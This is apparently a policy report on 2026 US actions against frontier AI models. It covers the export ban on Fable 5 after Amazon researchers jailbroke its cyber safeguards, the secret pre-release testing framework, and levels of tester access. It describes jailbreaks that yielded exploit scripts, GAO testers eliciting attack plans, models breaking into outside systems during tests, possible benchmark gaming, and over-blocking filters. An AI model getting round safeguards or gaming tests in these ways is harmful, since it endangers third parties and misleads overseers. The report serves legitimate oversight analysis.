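| Other models | He presents no comparison | Weaker models found the same flaws | Security experts agree in an open letter, but most had not read the report |
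| Request to repair it | Amodei refused | The finding did not justify a recall | Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 |
| Quality of the safeguards | They had failed | They were the strongest it had ever used | Government testers agree that they were strong, according to Anthropic |

Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand. The Politico report that Bove cites somewhat supports Sacks's claim that officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, but it does not establish how much time or evidence they gave Anthropic. Reuters' source says the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day of the order. If that was the first contact about the jailbreak, Anthropic had hours to respond.

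Katie Moussouris, the outside expert, founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic gave her the research paper and that she appears to be its only outside reader. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to review the code for security problems, and they got further only with several manual steps, which produced scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders do this work every day.

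Her description can be reconciled with Anthropic's admission that the model wrote an exploit demonstration. To check whether a repair works, a defender often has to trigger the flaw first, and a script that triggers it can also help an attacker. People who read the same result could therefore call it routine maintenance or the beginning of a weapon.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the paper, but Anthropic chose her to read it. The government testers work for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account comes from Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence than a report published by CAISI would be. If it is accurate, though, experts in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards he had treated as inadequate.

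### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Its export bureau, BIS, can send one to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They suit emergencies because a buyer could otherwise rush to import the goods while officials wrote a rule.

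The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague who is not a U.S. permanent resident, the law treats this as sending the design to Brazil.

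Applying these rules to a chatbot requires deciding what Anthropic exports. Of at least three candidates, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the model's weights the clearest fit. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees who work directly with them, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

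Another possibility is that some of the model's answers are exports. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might therefore be an export, while a recipe would not. This theory could justify filtering certain answers, but it is hard to use it to justify restricting the whole model. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

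The third candidate is access to the running model, where the government's case looks weakest. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the weights or the program.

The government could reply that a customer can learn a good deal about a model from enough of its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that the argument works, because the deemed-export rule covers only a program's source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code.

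The Remote Access Security Act raises the same doubt here as for rented chips, and Rozenshtein points out that the House felt it necessary to pass the bill in January 2026. He still considers the legal framework behind the order plausible on its face, whereas Harvard Law Review calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of its technology. The legal authority seems strongest for the weights and most doubtful for ordinary use, where the order had almost all its effect.

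Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but he restricted the citizens of every foreign country, including US allies. He cited a statute about emerging technologies as well, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before officials identify a technology for control. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had met those requirements.

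BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but that "is informed" letters do not require their approval. That may be right for the letters in general, but it does not show that Commerce could skip the separate process for emerging technologies if the order relied on the statute that sets out that process.

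The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials" that the government may not restrict under its sanctions powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block.

### The harm and the order's reach

Officials and their allies have mentioned at least three dangers. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and Sacks wrote about anyone who might reach Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable 5. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak. A press report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo also mentions a worry about a South Korean telecommunications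 company to which Anthropic had given Mythos.

These dangers call for different remedies. To keep out military intelligence services, a developer has to check customers and watch for accounts that hide their location. To stop hackers in general, it needs safeguards that apply to everyone, but the order left Americans legally free to use the model. If an intruder had got in through an approved Mythos customer, the developer would need to control such accounts more tightly, because improving Fable 5's filters would not address that route.

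Restricting Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak in Fable 5 was particularly hard to justify. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards for its users to bypass, and Anthropic had selected those users for defensive work. The government seems to have later agreed, since it allowed Mythos 5 back first.

### What the evidence could establish

Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed from the department's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's role, and he did not give them a test result. The House members' letter had asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the participants' names, and the results for other companies' models. These are the right requests, and officials could answer at least the last two without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

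Most of the public evidence on marginal risk comes from Anthropic. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. If that is correct, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not have gotten from a cheaper model.

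The targets in this comparison may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the models. The flaws in the Amazon report were known or planted, and Anthropic describes the known ones as minor and relatively simple. To find out whether the jailbreak exposed the abilities that make Mythos special, testers would have had to try it on harder targets that GPT-5.5 could not manage. The comparison is therefore good evidence against the demonstration that alarmed officials, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might unlock.

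Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) offers some evidence on the harder question. In it, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, says that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a complete attack without human help. He adds that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel for flaws and that Amazon had not claimed it could. Stamos led the campaign against the order, so he is not neutral, but his claims are specific enough for a government tester to check within days.

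The open letter that Stamos organised had more than 40 signatures after its first weekend and eventually more than 100, according to SC Media. The signatories included security leaders from Zoom, Adobe and Sophos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Anthropic disagrees with its supporters here and says that Mythos 5 exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Since Moussouris was apparently the only outsider who had read the Amazon paper, the letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

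Defenders of the order also have a reasonable argument that does not depend on this jailbreak. Outsiders found a way past the safeguards within days of the release, despite thousands of hours of prior testing. Others might soon find a more serious jailbreak, and Anthropic itself expected that someone eventually would. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, adds that even if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, one of its successors would be.

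This supports close monitoring and a plan for rapid withdrawal, but not withdrawing a model over every jailbreak, however minor, because every current model has some. Anthropic was probably right that applying that standard to all companies would stop nearly all new releases.

### Lighter measures and selective enforcement

If Sacks's account is correct, the government first tried a lighter measure by asking Anthropic to repair the safeguard, which would make the case for the order considerably stronger. The eventual settlement also suggests that the order gave the government leverage, since Anthropic trained the new classifier only after both models were shut down. But if a new classifier was enough to end the restriction, the government could have demanded one within a week or two and ordered the shutdown only if Anthropic failed to deliver it.

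Commerce could also have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to a weaker model until the repair was ready. People who used Fable 5 for other work would hardly have noticed. Or it could have restricted only customers from the countries that worried Lutnick, and given Anthropic a few days to set up identity checks. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, somewhat overstates the difficulty when it argues that controls by nationality are unworkable for cloud services because users can disguise their location and an American can forward answers abroad. Anthropic's current programme for security professionals checks official identity documents, though such checks take time to set up and the order allowed none.

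The order also raised suspicions about the government's motive, because GPT-5.5 was not restricted in the same way. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on frontier models may be justified, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind this one.

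Sacks denied any connection to the earlier disputes. He could point out that Anthropic had advertised Mythos as unusually dangerous and asked for regulation, so officials had a reason to treat it differently from GPT-5.5. The public record is not enough to establish motive, which would be easier to judge if Commerce had tested several companies' models against the same published standard.

The order also seemed inconsistent with the department's policy on chips. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, noted that BIS had stopped Fable 5 while permitting sales of advanced chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Under the two policies, a Chinese company could get permission to buy chips to train its own models, but a British hospital could not use Fable 5 to check its software.

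Outsiders had few ways to correct a mistake. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, but the department had published no criteria for granting one or lifting the controls. Members of Congress could only ask questions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical facts. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei had proposed such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein and Warner also want Congress to write the rules.

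Kessler told the hearing that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, and that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order. That order is formally voluntary, but after the export controls on Fable 5, a developer might reasonably treat it as compulsory.

### The costs during and after the shutdown

Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days and to Mythos 5 for at least 14, just as more attackers were starting to use AI. The order did not affect models from other companies or countries, and Moussouris says attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and similar systems. During the shutdown, the Chinese security company 360 presented a tool that it said could compete with Mythos, though that claim needs testing.

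According to National Law Review (2026), companies that used Fable 5 in customer service, programming tools or agents that choose models automatically had to find every connection to it, switch to another model and check that the replacement met their contracts and privacy rules. They also had to consider whether foreign employees could reach a restricted model indirectly. Much of this work fell on firms that had never used Fable 5 for anything related to security.

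R Street Institute expects longer-lasting harm, because foreign governments and companies have learned that Washington can cut off an American model without notice or explanation. They now have more reason to develop their own models or buy them elsewhere. If many do, future US restrictions will reach fewer users. This prediction is plausible, particularly for hospitals and power companies that cannot risk losing a system overnight.

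The settlement still hinders legitimate work. Anthropic admits that its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As a safety margin, it had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and security workers had joked about the filters on launch day. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the change slows down the very people who fix software. She also expects other US developers to make their filters more sensitive so that the government will not single them out.

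Anthropic has not said how much the rate of false alarms rose, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose customers send a million harmless coding requests a day and attackers send 100 dangerous ones. If a stricter filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests instead of 90 percent, but blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones instead of 1 percent, it stops nine more dangerous requests and 10,000 more harmless ones each day. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but it isn't if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

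An attacker might not have to leave Anthropic's website, because when the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and reproduce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the classifier adds almost no protection against what the Amazon researchers showed. It is useful mainly for harder requests, where Fable 5 might succeed and Opus 4.8 would fail.

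Moussouris has seen a security rule go wrong like this before. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered defenders who shared information about flaws and attacks. She spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated the text and eventually won exemptions. Access to Fable 5 was restored much faster, but its users still have the stricter filter.

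### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed a scale with four criteria and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding would score roughly as follows.

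| Criterion | What earns a high score | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks or targets | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill and only one or two attempts | Low to medium |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online | Medium at first, high after the order |

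The low score for capability gain depends heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and a trial on harder targets could raise it. The score for breadth is debatable because the technique worked on several flaws but exposed a limited kind of work. Moussouris's account of several manual steps suggests a low score for ease of weaponization, though the requests themselves needed no great skill, which could justify a higher one.

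The dispute made the technique easier to discover. Before June 12, few people knew about it beyond the researchers and those they had told. The shutdown made it a news story, and people on both sides then described it publicly. A government that restricts a model over a secret weakness may publicize that weakness, which is another reason to allow time for a confidential repair first.

The proposal does not yet specify how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3 and the Amazon finding gets 0, 1, 1 and 3. The total of 5 out of 12 looks moderately serious, even though the 0 for capability gain means that attackers gained nothing new. Letting capability gain cap the total would be better, because a well-known but useless technique could then never count as an emergency. The developers would also have to fix the date of the "existing tools" they compare with. Otherwise a series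 of small gains could escape notice, which is a problem with any measure of marginal risk.

Even a good scale would need an independent scorer. Anthropic has an interest in low scores for its own models, and Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is an investor in Anthropic. CAISI could do the scoring, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. A panel of outside testers with confidential access to the evidence would be more credible. In June, such a panel could have tried the jailbreak on harder targets before Lutnick decided whether to shut down the model.

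## The unpublished US framework for testing models before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Federal agencies finished designing the testing framework by August 1, but the White House did not publish it, so outsiders cannot say what result a model needs or what happens if it does badly.

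### Executive Order 14409

The order is milder than an earlier draft. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as the most significant change.

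*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, requires several departments to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The most important decision is when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

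This label depends on what a model can do, so it is a better guide to danger than a compute threshold. But it concerns only hacking. It would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a pathogen.

A developer that joins the framework can ask whether its model is covered, even during development. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The order does not define this term, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the developer and the government now choose the partners together.

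Section 3(c) states that nothing in the testing provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law and policy journal Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. Another provision preserves agencies' existing authority, and Commerce claimed such authority when it restricted Fable 5. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

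*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as the "scaffolding" that a workable mandatory system would need. That is fair, since the lack of a good test was one of the main weaknesses of the earlier licensing proposals. But the benchmark is useful only if it measures the danger accurately, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

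### Where a developer can lose time

Officials can delay a model without refusing it. The following table traces a covered model from the first enquiry to public release.

| Stage | What the order provides | How the developer could lose time |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The NSA director determines whether the model is covered | The order sets no deadline for an answer |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Testing starts late, or officials ask for more time |
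| Choice of partners | The developer and the government select them together | They disagree about a company, and no published criteria settle the matter |
| Public release | No rule | Officials ask the developer to keep the model with its partners for longer |

The benchmark is classified, so developers cannot avoid the first wait by running it themselves. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says companies should expect to ask the government if their models have significant hacking abilities. A company that then retrains its model may have to ask again.

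The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It does not limit how long access may stay restricted to those partners. If the NSA took ten days to classify a model, the government used its full 30 days, and officials then asked the developer to serve only trusted partners for two more weeks, the public would wait 54 days without anyone having refused anything.

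The law firm Skadden suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider building the government's 30 days into their release schedules. Dean Ball explains in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that delays are expensive because developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 54-day wait uses up 45 percent of it. The loss is smaller if the developer needed the time for its own tests or if its rivals also have to wait, but foreign developers outside the framework don't have to.

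### GPT-5.6, Astra and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, but that day Sam Altman announced that, at the government's request, the model would start as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. In a statement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part. The business news site PYMNTS instead describes them as partners approved by the administration. If OpenAI needed that approval, the arrangement was licensing rather than notification. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, which supports PYMNTS' description.

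On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to a press report that the Center for American Progress quotes. A 12-day delay is modest if officials used it to check a real danger, but the public does not know which danger they had in mind or what they learned that made a wider release acceptable. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so they may not have had a fixed standard to apply. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

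In early August the White House said the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and its thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Semafor, those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on August 4, shortly before officials were due to brief them. Both accounts can be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also noted that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

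OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. The UK's AISI tested the same model and did report results, including unflattering ones about attacks nobody had requested. A government can therefore publish useful information about a model's hacking abilities without giving attackers instructions.

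The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. One of its experts, Tim Harper, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pressing for answers on October 6. A week later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could weaken safety, since AISI needs access to American models to test them. By early December the White House had announced neither a publication date nor any change to the framework.

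On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate, public one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of checks: internal controls on models, a team to verify the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

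CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December 3 meeting with officials, each company agreed to hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of its board committee by January 31, 2027. These measures may improve how companies supervise themselves, but they do not let anyone check the government's own tests.

### Why critics call this licensing

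Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the administration now controls the standards for new models, who gets to use them early and when they are released, without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one.

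Conner imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. But without published criteria, an excluded organisation would struggle to prove that officials had broken a rule. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction, and perhaps to keep the power to overturn restrictions itself.

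The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from another political direction. It objects that the government has no published threshold for intervening, does not have to give reasons and offers no appeal. It also points to Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, who said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Cato says this may be jawboning, in which officials use informal threats to get what they have not ordered by law. It warns that a future administration could punish a developer whose model it considered politically biased and cite safety as the reason.

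Cato goes too far in claiming that companies cannot turn to the courts, since Legion Legaltech sued over the June order. But that lawsuit challenged a written order, and a judge has much less to review when a developer has agreed to a request. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model is also unlikely to complain.

Ball had called the executive order an involuntary licensing system when Trump signed it. Later that month he argued that even the administration did not know what standard models had to meet, and so would refuse every general release until it had one. That prediction was too pessimistic, because officials cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks of his essay, before the framework was ready. His worry about expertise is harder to dismiss because, according to Hyperdimensional, senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's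 testing centre, within days of his appointment.

Ball again proposes private certification, this time by auditors who would check whether developers follow their own published safety plans and how they use AI internally to build more AI. Different auditors could specialise in hacking or biology, while security agencies continued to test for the threats they know best. Ball concedes that auditors would at first hold a company to standards it had written itself, but he argues that the leading companies are currently best placed to write good standards and that the auditors would learn from experience. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which would be among the companies writing the standards, so his argument deserves careful examination.

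Whether "licensing" is the right word depends mainly on what happens to a company that declines. In June, thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4* relayed New York Times reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to government review and that the administration was pressing Meta, the only holdout. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, but it could apparently hold out for a while, which it could not have done under a compulsory licence. OpenAI was in a weaker position on June 26. Two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival's best models off the market, and OpenAI now had its own model waiting for release, so the government's request worked much like a temporary refusal.

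### The case for a voluntary, secret test

The administration's first defence of the framework is that it is voluntary. Its order invites developers to cooperate and gives officials no new power to block a release. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026) also identifies advantages for developers who take part, including a say in which partners get early access. BGR calls the framework "a workable starting point".

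Speed is another advantage. The agencies finished the framework within the 60 days the order gave them, whereas a licensing law might have taken years. They can also change a benchmark faster than Congress can amend a statute, which matters because each new model can do things its predecessor could not. A month of government testing also costs a developer much less than the full certification process that some supporters of licensing propose.

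The White House did not respond to CBS News's repeated requests for comment, but there are plausible reasons for secrecy. A benchmark may contain unpatched software flaws or reflect what the NSA knows about foreign attackers. If developers knew the individual tasks, a dishonest one could train its model to fail them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to cheat on emissions tests. Even an honest developer might accidentally train on published tasks, and a high score would then no longer show that the model could handle unfamiliar systems.

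These are good reasons to hide the tasks and some of the results, but not to hide how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Knowing the deadline for a review does not help an attacker. The framework itself is not classified, so the administration could publish most of its procedural rules without declassifying the benchmark.

### Can a secret test demonstrate a danger?

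A secret test can demonstrate a danger to a judge or an expert who is allowed to examine it. How much everyone else can learn from hearing that a model failed depends on what they know about the test.

Suppose 10 percent of the models developers submit have a dangerous ability, and the benchmark detects 90 percent of those. If it also flags 2 percent of the harmless models, a flagged model has an 83 percent chance of being dangerous. If it flags 10 percent of the harmless models, the chance is 50 percent, and if it flags 30 percent of them, the chance is 25 percent. Someone who does not know the false alarm rate cannot tell whether an official warning is strong or weak evidence.

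The agencies could estimate that rate by running the benchmark on models whose hacking abilities AISI and others have already measured. They could then publish the rate without revealing any tasks. The estimate would be rough at first, because there are few frontier models to compare, but it would be more informative than just stating that a model had crossed a classified threshold.

To decide whether a restriction is necessary, officials would need not only a reliable test result but also an assessment of the model's marginal risk and of whether a lighter measure would be enough. They could explain most of their reasoning on the last two points in public.

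### Three ways to let others check

The simplest reform is to publish the criteria and keep the test items secret. OpenAI already publishes a definition of its "Critical" level, and the government could describe its own threshold in similar terms. Developers could then estimate in advance whether a model was likely to qualify. They might prepare for the published criteria and neglect other dangers, so the agencies would have to revise those criteria regularly.

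In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published results from covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), a tester got past the safeguards of all four and obtained plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Outside experts judged that the plans would work. GAO described the scenarios and its findings but withheld the prompts, the recipes and the name of the model behind each plan.

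Readers can therefore see what GAO was looking for and how it judged success, but not which product performed worst. A regulator would also need a comparison with ordinary web search to establish marginal risk. Still, the example shows that officials can publish some details of a test and withhold others.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

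The centres would be much more independent of the companies than of the government. Under the proposal, they would be designated by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A laboratory that relies on the department for its budget may hesitate to report that the department's benchmark is poor. The proposal would be stronger if reviewers could also report their findings to Congress or a court. The proposal would also add time and cost, though the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already work under federal contracts.

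The third option is for officials to give the developer a written decision whenever they ask it to delay or narrow a release. In it, they would name the dangerous ability, summarise the evidence, explain why existing safeguards are inadequate and state what would end the restriction. They could show any classified part to the developer's employees who have security clearance. The executive order already allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could start doing this without a new law.

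A written decision helps the company most, because it knows the model and can spot a mistake or repair a weak safeguard. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received the evidence only verbally. But a private decision does not inform competitors or the public. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the settlement over Fable 5 because the government negotiated it privately and left no clear guidance for the next company. Publishing a summary once the danger has passed would solve much of this problem.

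With published criteria, OpenAI could have known before GPT-5.6's launch day whether to expect a limited preview. From a written decision, it could have learned what to change, or that officials had no specific reason. Outside reviewers might not have finished within 12 days, so they would be more useful for checking the benchmark between releases than for examining every model. The administration could publish the criteria first, since that requires no new institution, and begin issuing written decisions with the next model it asks a developer to hold back.

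## Who may test frontier models

Every restriction so far has depended on someone's tests of a model. The Commerce Department acted on a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and the government's August framework uses a classified benchmark. Usually the developer decides who else may test a model. Any customer can prompt a public model within the terms of service, but a researcher who wants to switch off its safeguards or examine its internals needs the developer's consent.

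During several tests in 2026, models broke into the systems of organisations that were not involved. These accidents are the best safety argument for restricting testing itself.

### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access gives full access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts access to a model without its safeguards as black-box, because the tester still sees only outputs. But that model is riskier to share than the public version, so it has its own row here.

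| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can find |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model as customers use it | Jailbreaks and faults in ordinary use |
| Interface without safeguards | A version without trained refusals or filters | How much dangerous help the model could give if its safeguards failed |
| Internal model data | For example, the probability of each possible next token | Rare behaviour, and more exact estimates of ability |
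| Full weights | Everything inside the model, with the freedom to change it | Hidden abilities, and weaknesses that only the strongest attacks expose |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can write an attack on a certain kind of server. The public version refuses, and the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are hiding it. Testing a version without safeguards would remove much of this uncertainty, especially if the tester can also read the reasoning the model writes before answering.

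Access to a model's internal data helps testers find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly. With full access, the tester can also run a program that calculates how small changes to an input affect the output and uses this to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Or the tester can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for abilities it has learned but doesn't normally display.

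Testers can do most of this work without a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model. Charnock and colleagues note a remaining risk, that outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design. Still, the risk of theft is a weak reason to keep trusted testers at the lowest level of access.

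Testers cannot detect some problems by examining only the model. If they can also examine the training data, for example, they can check whether it contains a benchmark's answers. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which also includes source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum, because they are easy to repeat and show how the system behaves in use. This position is compatible with wanting more than black-box tests, but treating them as sufficient is a mistake. Google came close to doing so in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

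### A week to look for danger

Most outside testers get the kinds of access listed near the bottom of the table. Charnock and colleagues found that these testers usually got black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to do their work. Testers had one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most models.

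A tester with a week can try known jailbreaks and run existing benchmarks, but seldom has time to design a new test or repeat a failed one. A rushed tester may therefore miss a danger or overestimate one. A longer testing period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the testers examine a version that nobody will release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes several practical obstacles to testing. Some software faults appear only after hours of testing, and limits on the number of requests slow the work. A developer may also update the model partway through, or substitute a weaker one when its servers are busy, in which case a tester who doesn't notice will report on the wrong model.

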